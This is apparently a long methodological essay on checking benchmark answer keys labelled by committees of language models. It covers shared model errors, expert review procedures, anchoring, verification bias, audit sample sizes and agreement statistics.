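These percentages exclude subjective items, which have no clear best answer. They also depend on reference labels from GPT-5.4, which used the judgements of several strong models to classify each item as correctly labelled, mislabelled or subjective. If strong models share a mistake, the method will flag a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may well confirm the flag. The 95% therefore measures agreement with a panel of strong models, and precision under human review could be lower. On GPQA Diamond, the precision estimate is instead biased downward. Land and Bikel judged its science questions too difficult to check without experts and assumed that all the labels were correct, so any real errors the method found there counted as false alarms.

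The method can wrongly flag a correct key when an item is too hard for every model. If the item has an attractive wrong option, the best models may choose it consistently while weaker ones guess and are sometimes right, so the falling curve fits better. The method also works only when the models' answers differ. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every general model gave the same answer, usually the correct one. They separately examined the items where the models unanimously rejected the key, the same signal that Yue and Vance used.

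A committee of three is too small to fit such curves, but public leaderboards often have results from dozens of models. An auditor who can get the results for every item can apply the method without running new models. With fewer results, counting only the strongest models' votes loses little precision.

### Errors that the committee never flags

A committee can miss most of the errors in an answer key even when most of its flags are correct. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among Yue and Vance's 5,406 questions, and all 12 models gave answers that differed from the old key on only 34 of them. The committee therefore found 40% of these known errors, with a flag precision of about 91%.

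Adding the 29 new errors to both counts would raise the committee's share to 63 out of 114, or 55%. This would be misleading, because the committee led Yue and Vance to those 29. The share of errors a method finds has to be measured on errors that someone else found without its help.

Requiring unanimity from so many models probably explains some of the misses. If each of 12 models independently had a 95% chance of rejecting a wrong key and choosing the right answer, all 12 would do so only 54% of the time, while at least ten would do so 98% of the time. Under these assumptions, a threshold of ten votes would catch many more errors, but it would also add false alarms.

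The committee's flags alone don't give the benchmark's error rate. The 63 confirmed errors are 1.2% of the MMLU questions, so the error rate is at least that high. If the committee found 40% of the wrong keys across all these questions, there would be about 158 in total, or 2.9%. This rough estimate may be too low, because the errors that experts notice are probably also the ones that models notice. Gema and colleagues' estimate of 6.49% is higher partly because it includes unclear questions and other faults.

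The 23.8% in the cybersecurity audit is likewise precision, the share of flagged items checked by the verifier that were confirmed errors. The audit stresses that this is not the share of bad labels in the benchmarks. The 238 confirmed errors are about 0.5% of all the questions, but that figure leaves out wrong labels that the committee accepted or the verifier did not examine.

Even a precise method can miss many faults because there are so many unflagged items. In Land and Bikel's study, 81% of the 874 items with a positive score (about 710) were mislabelled or subjective. Only 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items had the same problems, but that is roughly 550 more.

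Changing the agreement threshold will not reveal an error that the models and the key share. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) gives an example of shared errors from outside benchmarks. Four model outputs recorded whether companies' annual filings stated a numerical limit in their debt agreements, and a researcher then read samples of the filings. All 40 sampled from one group of unanimous "yes" answers did state a limit, but an estimated 5.2% of the unanimous "no" answers were wrong, with a confidence interval of 2.5 to 9.2%. Because the votes were unanimous whether the "no" was right or wrong, the errors could be found only by reading the filings.

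Models may also have learned a published key's errors from the benchmark itself. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the labels their method had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that Skywork may have been trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or that its makers may have tuned it too closely to them. If an auditor flags a label only when every model on the committee rejects it, one model that has learned the error will keep it from being flagged.

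An auditor can find errors that the committee shares with the key only by checking some items that the committee did not flag. The medical audit included 60 randomly chosen questions that all 12 models had answered in line with the key, mixed in with the others so that the auditor could not tell them apart. This check would be more informative with human experts than with a model auditor, which may make the same mistakes as the models that voted.

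## Resolving disputed items with human experts

Experts decide the items on which a committee split or contradicted a published key. A careful review takes six steps in both cases:

1. Give each item to experts in its subject, because a generalist can miss the same mistake as the models.
2. Have each expert answer before seeing the label or the votes, so that a suggested answer can't shape the first judgement.
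3. Then show the expert the models' reasons and sources, in case the expert overlooked something.
4. Use at least two experts who work separately, so that one person's slip doesn't become the label.
5. If they still differ, have another expert adjudicate, so that the more confident of the two doesn't simply win.
6. Record one of five outcomes (keep, relabel, rewrite, drop or leave uncertain), so that nobody has to force an answer onto a faulty question.

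### Matching experts to items

ImageNet, a benchmark that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, had a photograph of a sidewinder labeled "Saharan horned viper". The two snakes look almost identical to non-experts. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, corrected the label after tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also cite earlier research in which one expert's label was more accurate on such fine distinctions than the average of ten crowd workers' labels, which suggests that finding the right specialist is better than adding more generalists.

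Subjects also differ in how much reviewers can settle. Zhai and colleagues looked at the items in Humanity's Last Exam that had not passed their first check. In mathematics and biology, reviewers judged more than 92% of the question texts to be sound. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left roughly 67 to 77% uncertain. The difference may come from the questions or from the experts available. For each item that stayed uncertain, the researchers recorded the reason and the kind of specialist who could resolve it, so that a later team can continue the work.

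### Answering before seeing the votes

People tend to move towards an answer suggested to them, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 crowd workers, who chose which theme labels applied to quotes from community discussions. Workers who saw no suggestions chose, by majority, only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. Among workers who saw GPT-4's labels first, this share was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the labels were displayed.

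The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of human labels. The average score was 0.47 with the unassisted labels and 0.79 with the assisted ones, where 1 is perfect. Workers also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per item compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, although part of the extra time went on answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

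These workers were not experts, and several themes could fit one quote, so the effect may be smaller for a factual question with a clear answer. But experts can be strongly anchored too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

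Other studies found less anchoring among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found over-reliance on AI advice and four that did not. In all four, experts did a task that matched their own work. Three of the nine also met this condition, and they found much weaker effects. But the mammography experiment met it too, so a benchmark maker shouldn't assume that expertise is enough protection.

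According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), having people decide before they see an AI's answer reduces over-reliance but doesn't remove it. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert gave up a correct estimate for a wrong suggestion. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one. It had more influence under time pressure, and more experienced experts relied on it less.

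An expert who answered a few minutes ago may be more reluctant to change that answer than one who answered two weeks ago. Still, a blind first answer takes little extra time, because the expert has to work through the item anyway. The review software should save this answer before it shows the expert anything else. The benchmark maker can then count how often experts changed their minds, and how often they moved towards the committee's answer.

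The form should also make disagreement easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. If an expert has to write a paragraph to change a label but only press a button to keep it, some wrong labels will go uncorrected because of the extra work. Asking for a short reason in both cases avoids this.

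### Five engineers for each coding task

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described a large review of this kind. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark in which models change existing software and hidden tests check the result. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks as possibly broken. Five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, judging it from the instructions, the tests and a reference solution before reading the filter's analysis. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision.

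| | Broken tasks | Share of the 286 flagged | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |
| Agent-assisted review | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |

In one broken task, the instructions showed a line of text that began with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would have failed.

The engineers found more faults than the agents did, particularly tests that let incomplete solutions pass. They may have been better at noticing these, or they may have been stricter. Every task they saw had already raised suspicion, and the analysis they read after their first judgement explained why. OpenAI does not report how many engineers changed their minds after reading it, which would have shown how much it influenced them. OpenAI also says that "not broken" was never the most common label on a flagged task, but does not explain why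 the engineers' total still leaves out 37 of the 286.

The other 445 tasks did not get this review, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. Engineers who see only flagged tasks may also come to expect a fault in each one. Mixing in undisputed items as controls helps with this bias. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this in a human review of labels that models had disputed. In *BioEVAL*, experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that all 21 models got right. If reviewers object to the controls nearly as often as to the disputed items, they are probably too ready to find fault.

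### Showing the models' reasons

Experts who see the models' answers after judging an item blind can correct their own mistakes. Volkov and colleagues cite a case study on difficult ImageNet pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators. The annotators accepted the model's label, or added it to their own, about half the time, and otherwise kept their answer. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models do better together than either does alone.

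This is plausible, since each side seems to have caught the other's mistakes. But the annotators judged these disputes themselves after seeing the model's answer, so anchoring may account for some of the changes. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, even though the software presented the model's predictions anonymously and as optional. Apart from these disputes, the conclusion rests on the team's experience of re-annotating 50,000 pictures, not on a controlled comparison.

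*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that showing a system's rationale doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance and can increase trust in wrong advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do help when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. The most useful material to show experts is therefore something they can check quickly, such as a calculation or the relevant paragraph of an accounting standard.

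It also makes sense to hide the models' names and the vote count from the expert, who may not know how many mistakes models share. The software can show each distinct reason once, with the strongest argument for every option that received a vote.

### Settling differences between reviewers

Even well-qualified reviewers disagree on some items. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. Two reviewers trained in logic each examined half the items, then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the original formula was correct on 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items. A single reviewer could not have identified these disputed items. The two resolved each disagreement through discussion.

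Discussion can bring out a fact that one reviewer missed, but it can also end with one reviewer deferring to another. An adjudicator who took no part in the discussion gives some protection against this, especially if they answer the question before reading the others' arguments. In the audit of *HEART-Bench*, three experts answered blind and a fourth settled their disagreements. None of the four had helped build the benchmark, but the fourth did not answer blind.

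The benchmark's makers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check all 673 questions with the answer key visible, and it found no problem with any of them. On 11% of the audited questions, at least one blind expert had chosen a different option from the key. Because the model approved every question, its check didn't help identify those on which a qualified person might choose differently, though it may have been right every time, since the labels survived adjudication.

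If the same kind of dispute recurs, the instructions may be at fault. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) has a senior expert settle each item, then uses the pattern of disagreements to revise the labelling rules. When reasonable experts disagree more fundamentally, a larger group decides. A group decision suits a dataset meant to record the prevailing expert opinion. In a multiple-choice benchmark, a narrow vote among experts is better evidence that the question has no single best answer than that the majority is right, so the adjudicator should be free to rewrite the question or leave its answer marked as uncertain.

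### The five outcomes

| Outcome | When to choose it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The question is sound and the label is the best answer | Save the experts' answers and reasons |
| Relabel | The question is sound, but another option is best | Correct the key and recalculate any published scores |
| Rewrite | Experts can repair the fault without changing what the question tests | Treat the result as a new item |
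| Drop | Experts cannot repair the fault | Publish the reason and the item's subject |
| Leave uncertain | The available experts cannot establish the answer | Keep the item out of the main score and say what would settle it |

Zhai and colleagues' corrections include both relabelled answers and rewritten questions. In one computer science question, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word, and the task is to find how often the second model accepts a word if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, on the grounds that computer calculations can differ slightly. The experts changed it to exactly 100%, as the theory implies. A chemistry question needed rewording because the molecular masses it gave could not all be correct.

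For each repair, two expert teams independently proposed changes to the question, the solution and the answer. Models could suggest further versions. An internal expert then chose or combined the proposals, making as few edits as possible. The researchers looked for positive evidence that an item was right and note that "high solver agreement is not regarded as proof of correctness".

The tested models' accuracy rose by about 30 to 40 percentage points on the items whose question or answer the experts had changed. Correct repairs would have this effect, because a correct answer is scored as wrong when the answer key is wrong. But the models that suggested repairs may make some of the same mistakes as the tested models, and scores would also rise if the experts accepted such a mistake. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that the repairs were correct.

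Some disputed items are better flagged than relabelled. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark on the safety of AI tutors, a senior researcher reviewed 57 of 1,500 questions that had passed one check and failed another. The researcher removed 21 that did not test the intended risk. The other 36 were valid but fitted more than one category, so they stayed in with a flag.

### A rewritten item needs a new vote

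The committee's votes apply only to the wording the models saw. A small edit can make a second option correct, or make the right one so obvious that the question no longer tests anything. The expert who made the edit knows the intended answer, so they can't easily judge whether the new wording leads other people to it.

A rewritten item should go through the whole procedure again, including a new committee vote and a blind answer from an expert who did not write it. *HEART-Bench* reruns its full model screen on every edited item. Zhai and colleagues also audited each repaired question, answer and solution.

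If the models agree with the intended answer after the maker rewords the question, the old wording was probably the problem. If they still disagree but the experts reach the answer independently, the question may be hard, and the maker can keep it. Rewriting it until the models agree would be a mistake, because the benchmark would then contain only questions that are easy for these models or on which they share an error that an expert has accepted.

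### What dropping items does to a benchmark

Dropping every contested item is quicker than repairing them, and it improves the statistics. For *TWIST*, Panda (2026) built 200 items that test whether an AI system notices when a draft message contradicts an earlier conversation. Two people labelled the items without seeing the answer key, then discussed the doubtful ones with three models' votes visible and dropped 39.

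| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 200 | 161 |
| Items with a real contradiction | 74 | 38 |
| Agreement between the two people (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.565 | 0.851 |

Agreement rose because the items that caused disagreement were gone. Panda acknowledges this and treats the lower figure as the unbiased one. The tested systems also caught a larger share of the remaining contradictions, with one Gemini-based system rising from 65% to at least 76%.

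Many of the dropped items were faulty. Both annotators had independently marked 31 items as lacking the evidence needed to judge them. But the removals took out almost half of the benchmark's contradictions, which are the most important cases to test, and only three other items. The decisions also deserve some caution, because Panda led the discussion, was one of the two annotators and works for a company whose product the benchmark tests.

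Dropping disputed items can also hide differences between models. Suppose a benchmark has 1,297 undisputed and 103 disputed items, as Pan and Liew's did. One model scores 88% on the undisputed items and 50% on the disputed ones, and a second scores 86% and 30%. Over all 1,400 items, they score 85.2% and 81.9%. Without the disputed items, they score 88% and 86%, so the gap shrinks from 3.3 points to 2. Experts can prevent this loss by repairing the disputed items. If they can't, the maker should publish how many items were dropped from each subject, so that readers can see what the benchmark no longer covers.

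### How many expert hours this takes

Models can reduce experts' work by directing them to the most likely errors. In Brunello and colleagues' study, about 42% of the formulas in both datasets were wrong. A model labeled each formula correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposed a replacement for any it did not label correct. Reviewers would then check the uncertain formulas first, those labeled incorrect next and those labeled correct last.

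| Items to review before 90% of the formulas are right | FOLIO (275 items) | MALLS (100 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, in random order | 76% | 76% |
| Formulas rewritten from scratch by a model, in random order | 61% | 29% |
| Original formulas with the model's replacements, likeliest errors first | 20% | 5% |

The savings are large, but much of the gain comes from the models' replacement formulas, not the order of review. Correcting five of 100 MALLS items can raise accuracy by at most five points, so to reach 90%, at least 85% of the formulas must have been right after the replacements and before human review, up from 58% originally. A committee that only flags items would save less review work. The replacements also introduced errors, making up to 5% of 213 already correct formulas wrong. Brunello and colleagues simulated a reviewer who never makes a mistake. Even 90% accuracy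 is not good enough for most benchmarks' answer keys.

More than 97% of the items the model approved were correct. A benchmark maker could keep only these and skip expert review, but that would discard about half of each dataset. Brunello and colleagues warn that the discarded items might be the hardest ones.

The 17 to 34 hours estimated earlier for Pan and Liew's 103 disputed items covered only one review of each, and the full procedure takes longer. Suppose an expert needs 10 minutes to answer an item and 5 minutes to read the models' reasons, an adjudicator needs 20 minutes, and a rewrite takes 30 minutes, including a blind check by another expert. Suppose also that every disputed item needs rewriting, since Pan and Liew's experts revised or simplified all of them, and that 40% need an adjudicator. Of the other 1,297 items, suppose 5% need further reading and an adjudicator, and 2% need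 rewriting.

| Step | 103 disputed items | Other 1,297 items |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts answer blind | 34 hours | 432 hours |
| Both read the models' reasons | 17 hours | 11 hours |
| An adjudicator decides | 14 hours | 22 hours |
| Experts rewrite and check | 52 hours | 13 hours |
| Total | 117 hours | 478 hours |

Reviewing every item would take experts about 595 hours. If they review only the disputed items, they skip 93% of the items but save about 80% of the time, because each disputed item takes about three times as long as the others. Rewriting takes the most time. If only a third of the disputed items needed rewriting, the time spent on disputed items would fall to about 82 hours.

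## What a random expert audit can show

If experts review only the items on which the committee disagreed, any errors in the labels it agreed on go into the answer key undetected. To estimate how many of those labels are wrong, experts have to check a random sample of them.

### The same problem in medicine

Doctors who evaluate a screening test have a similar difficulty. They usually biopsy only patients whose screening result is abnormal, so they learn little about patients whose disease the test missed. The test then looks better at finding disease than it is. Statisticians call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. They had also reviewed 145 studies of medical tests from 1976 to 1980. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, 26% of these had unrecognised verification bias.

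Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain the correction with an imaginary cancer screening programme. Scans look abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of these 100, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

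The correction applies the rate found in each group to everyone in that group. Two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, or about 67, would have cancer, as would one-eighth of the 400 with normal scans, or 50. The scan therefore caught 67 of about 117 cancers, or only 57%.

A disputed benchmark item corresponds to an abnormal scan, and expert review to a biopsy. If experts never looked at an accepted item, the committee would seem to have caught every error. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the correction for several screening tests used together, a case closer to that of a committee. A benchmark maker can use the same approach to estimate separate error rates for items decided unanimously and items decided by majority.

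The corrected figure depends heavily on a few missed cases. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the estimate from 77% to 87%. They also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100%, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70%.

Pan and Liew's audit has the same weakness. If their 30 items were a random sample of the 1,297 that the committee labelled, each disagreement represents about 43 wrong labels. Experts revised or simplified all 103 disputed items. If all of these were faulty, the one disagreement in the audit implies that the committee caught about 70% of the faulty items (103 of 146). The estimate would have been 100% with no disagreements and 54% with two.

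The correction also assumes that only the test result influenced who had a biopsy. An expert who picks out accepted items that look suspicious will probably find more errors than a random sample would contain, so software should select the sample at random.

Accepted and disputed items also need equally careful checks. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test can look too accurate when researchers use a better reference method for positive results than for negative ones. If two experts and an adjudicator examine each disputed item but one expert only glances at each accepted item, the audit may miss errors in accepted items that the full review would have found.

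### Checking only the disagreements

Laboratories sometimes use discrepant analysis, in which they compare a new test with an established one and retest only the samples on which the two disagree. If they then use the retests to correct their results, the new test's measured agreement can rise but can hardly fall, because nobody retests the samples on which the tests agree, where both may be wrong.

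In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers investigated 62 disagreements and left 34 unresolved. After the corrections, the share of positive results that the new test had also found rose to 95.3%. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* describes a procedure even closer to a committee vote. Researchers ran a third test on the disputed samples and treated any result shared by two of the three tests as correct. They then judged the first two tests against these results, which both tests had helped to decide.

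The same thing can happen with an answer key. Suppose a committee agrees with the existing key on 950 of 1,000 items, and experts side with the committee on 30 of the other 50. The committee appears to be right on 980 items, or 98%. But if 40 of the 950 agreed answers are wrong, its real accuracy is 94%.

*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* handled disputed samples more carefully. An independent laboratory retested them without knowing the original results, and the paper reported the findings without changing its main agreement figures. Benchmark makers can also report the original agreement separately from the resolved disputes, but they still need to audit the items everyone agreed on.

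### Reading 29 out of 30

Suppose that Pan and Liew's 30 items were a random sample of the 1,297 committee labels and that the experts were always right. The observed agreement is 96.7%, but a sample this small is compatible with a wide range of true rates. The lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the rate p at which experts would agree on at least 29 items only 2.5% of the time:

30p²⁹(1 − p) + p³⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 82.8%.

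The upper end is the rate at which they would agree on 29 or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p³⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 99.9%.

About 0.1% to 17% of the 1,297 labels (1 to 220) could therefore be wrong. The answer key would be excellent at the low end of that range and unusable for most purposes at the high end.

| True error rate | Wrong labels among 1,297 | Chance that experts agree on at least 29 of 30 |
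|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 96% |
| 5% | 65 | 55% |
| 10% | 130 | 18% |
| 15% | 195 | 5% |
| 20% | 259 | 1% |

Even a perfect score of 30 out of 30 would not have ruled out an error rate of 9%.

The audit also gives very little information about the majority tier. Suppose that 1% of the 1,139 unanimous labels and 20% of the 158 majority labels are wrong. That makes about 11 and 32 wrong labels, or 3.3% of all 1,297. A random sample of 30 would then contain about one wrong label on average, and Pan and Liew's experts found one. The average would be the same if 3.3% of the labels in each tier were wrong.

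If the majority tier has a 20% error rate, experts should review all of it, which would remove about three-quarters of the wrong labels. If the errors are spread evenly, that review would remove only about 5 of the 43 wrong labels. The audit can't show which is the case because it includes only about four majority labels. Even if all of them were right, half of the labels in that tier could still be wrong.

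The result still makes an error rate of 20% or more very unlikely. It is reasonable support for using the labels as training data, but much weaker support for using them as an answer key. It can't establish that the committee is as good as an expert.

### An audit with 18 matches out of 30

*CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) also audited 30 model-made labels but got a much lower result. The benchmark tests whether models can analyse cause and effect in economics. For one part of it, four models voted on which family of statistical methods each of 259 economics papers belonged to. Two votes decided the label if no other answer had as many. One person then read 30 of the original papers and labelled them without seeing the votes.

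| Votes for the label | Papers audited | Annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Four of four | 4 | 4 |
| Three of four | 5 | 5 |
| Two of four | 16 | 9 |
| Tie or split vote, so no label | 5 | Not applicable |

The annotator matched 18 of the 30 papers, or 60%. Leaving out the five papers without a label raises this to 18 of 25, or 72%. Both figures are correct, so auditors have to report how they count items without a label.

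The 60% also understates agreement across the whole collection, because the researchers deliberately chose many difficult papers. The audit included 21 papers, out of 30, on which at most two models had agreed, compared with 116 out of 259 in the whole collection. Weighting these papers and the rest by their shares of the whole collection gives about 74% agreement.

The breakdown by votes is more useful than these totals. It suggests that labels with three or four votes are much more likely to be correct than labels with two, although nine matches out of nine are still compatible with an error rate of up to 28%. Some of the disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes, and because only one person labelled the papers, the audit can't separate human errors from model errors.

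The models also voted on whether each paper reported a positive or negative effect, and could answer "unclear". The annotator agreed with the models' label on only 10 of the 21 papers that had one. In 9 of the 11 disagreements, the models' label was "unclear" and the annotator gave a definite answer. So the low agreement came mostly from different standards for when to commit to an answer, and the audit instructions could have set a shared standard.

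### One error in 420, or one in 50

Wang (2026) reports a much larger audit in *MIRROR*, a benchmark that tests whether models know the limits of their own abilities. Language models wrote its 5,000 multiple-choice questions, and Wang kept a question if at least two of three other checks by models gave the same answer. Wang personally audited 420 items from six experiments without seeing the automated scores, and agreed with the automated labels on 89.8% of them.

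Wang reviewed the disagreements and attributed 40 of them to software that had misread a reply. One item was ambiguous, and only one was a labelling error. This gives an error rate of 0.24%, or 1 in 420.

That figure is misleadingly low for the questions. More than half of the audited items (220) came from one experiment in which Wang found no genuine errors. The one error was in a sample of 50 from the experiment that used the 5,000 questions, so the rate there was 2%. If those 50 items represent the whole experiment, about 100 questions have the same problem, compared with 12 at the pooled rate. The confidence interval for 1 out of 50 extends to almost 11%, or about 530 questions.

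Hiding the scores was a strength of this audit. But Wang probably knew the automated labels when reviewing the disagreements, and was judging the quality of Wang's own benchmark. An outside expert could have classified the disagreements instead.

Wang also had five people label another 600 items. Pairs of them agreed on 89.7% to 96.3% of the items, and all five agreed on 85.5%. Wang's 89.8% agreement with the software is close to the lowest agreement between two people, though the comparison is rough because the items were different.

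### Designing a better audit

Benchmark makers can avoid most of these problems by sampling each tier separately, as they would for a calibration set, and leaving out items that experts have already settled. To estimate the overall error rate, they then weight each tier by its real size:

overall error = (unanimous share × unanimous error) + (majority share × majority error).

Suppose experts check 100 of Pan and Liew's unanimous labels and find 1 wrong, then check 60 majority labels and find 12 wrong. The error rates are 1% and 20%. The unanimous tier contains 87.8% of the committee's labels and the majority tier 12.2%, so the overall estimate is

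0.878 × 1% + 0.122 × 20% = 3.3%.

Simply dividing the 13 errors by the 160 audited items would give 8.1%, because the audit deliberately included many majority items.

The audited items should go through the same blind review by two experts as the disputed ones. Mixing the two groups keeps the experts from knowing which labels the committee accepted. The benchmark maker should also decide beforehand how to count items with two defensible answers. These are faults in the benchmark even if the committee chose one of those answers.

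The maker needs to fix the sample size and the pass rule before the audit starts. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors among n random items is (1 − e)ⁿ. Suppose a tier passes only if the audit finds no errors. To show at 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, the sample must be large enough that a tier with 5% errors would pass at most 5% of the time. This requires at least 59 items, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%.

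| Error rate to rule out | Items to audit | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is one-fifth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 5% | 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 5% | 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 1% | 299 | 0 | 55% |
| 1% | 473 | 1 | 76% |

The smallest sample is often a poor choice. A tier with an error rate of only 1% would fail the 59-item test almost half the time, because one wrong label is enough to fail. Auditing 93 items and allowing one error would pass a good tier much more often, while still failing a bad one about as reliably.

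The table assumes that the tier is much larger than the sample. For a tier of 158 items, a sample of 49 with no errors is enough to rule out an error rate of 5%. For a tier this small, reviewing all 158 items may be a better use of the experts' time, because it also corrects the errors.

A maker who fails the test shouldn't simply draw another sample. A tier with 5% errors has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-item test, and a second attempt raises that to more than 9%. The plan should state in advance what happens after a failure, such as expert review of the whole tier.

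At 10 to 20 minutes per item, two experts would need a combined total of about 20 to 39 hours for 59 items and 100 to 199 hours for 299. Checking 59 items to bound the error rate at 5% is therefore practical for many benchmarks, but checking 299 to bound it at 1% would take much of the time the committee was supposed to save.

### Agreement by chance

An expert who guesses will sometimes match the label. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

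κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With four equally common answers, two people who guess independently agree 25% of the time. In *Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, options A and B hold 76.9% of the correct answers and D holds 4.2%, which leaves 18.9% for C. If A and B are equally common, two people who guess with these frequencies agree

0.3845² + 0.3845² + 0.189² + 0.042² = 33%

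of the time. If one of A and B is more common than the other, the figure is higher.

An agreement rate of 96.7% then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.95, so chance explains little of Pan and Liew's overall result. Chance agreement matters more for the few items that everybody finds hard. If an expert and the committee share a preference for early options, they will agree on some items that neither understands. The maker can prevent this by showing experts the options in a new random order and comparing the chosen text instead of the letter.

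A skewed distribution is a bigger problem when reviewers only approve or reject a label. If 97% of the labels are right, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 97% of the time. Kappa would be zero, because the approvals carry no information about which labels are wrong.

### Comparing the committee with an expert

To show that a committee can approximate expert verification, a benchmark maker has to have at least two experts label the same items separately, then compare the committee's agreement with each expert to the experts' agreement with each other. If the experts agree with each other on 97% of items, a committee that also agrees with each of them on 97% is doing about as well as another expert. If the experts agree with each other on 99.5%, that committee disagrees with each of them six times as often as they disagree with each other.

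The comparison should also include the answers GPT-4o originally proposed for Pan and Liew's questions. If these agree with the experts as often as the committee's do, the committee has added cost without improving the labels. Pan and Liew write that they "retained" the unanimous labels, which suggests that these were mostly GPT-4o's answers. If so, the committee could have changed labels only in the majority tier, and could have improved on GPT-4o in only about four of the 30 audited items.

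Detecting such an improvement takes a much larger sample. Suppose the committee's labels are right 97% of the time and GPT-4o's 90%. If experts check a separate random sample for each, they need about 190 items per sample to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If they check both answers on the same items, roughly 110 to 140 items are enough, depending on how many mistakes the two share.

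A small audit could miss a large difference between the committee and an expert, so finding no difference does not prove that the committee is as good. The maker should choose a margin in advance, the largest acceptable shortfall, and test whether the committee stays within it. If the committee and a human expert both agree with a reference expert on 97% of items, showing that the committee is less than 5 percentage points worse takes about 145 items for each. A margin of 2 points takes about 900 for each.

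### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a formal way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. They recommend using at least three people, who usually label the same 50 to 100 random items, although the test can work with two. The test treats a committee's final answer like that of a single model, and it works as follows:

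1. Leave out one annotator, and compare that person's answers and the model's answers with those of the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the omitted person does (ρ_model), and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model (ρ_human). Ties count for both.
3. Use a statistical test to check whether ρ_model > ρ_human − ε, where ε is a margin that allows for the model's lower cost.
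4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, because expert time is expensive, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some form of prompting. On two of the three datasets that experts had labelled, no model passed with simple prompts.

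The test is valuable because it compares the model with people on the same items, but a margin of 0.2 is far too large for an answer key. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 items and the committee chooses a different answer on 12. For each omitted expert, ρ_human is 1 and ρ_model is 0.88. The shortfall of 0.12 is significantly smaller than 0.2, so the committee passes the comparison with all three experts despite getting 12% of the labels wrong.

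Calderon and colleagues let the researcher choose the margin and list the consequences of annotation mistakes among the things to consider. For a benchmark, a margin of 0.01 or 0.02 would be more sensible, but the test would then need several hundred items. The choice matters because nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

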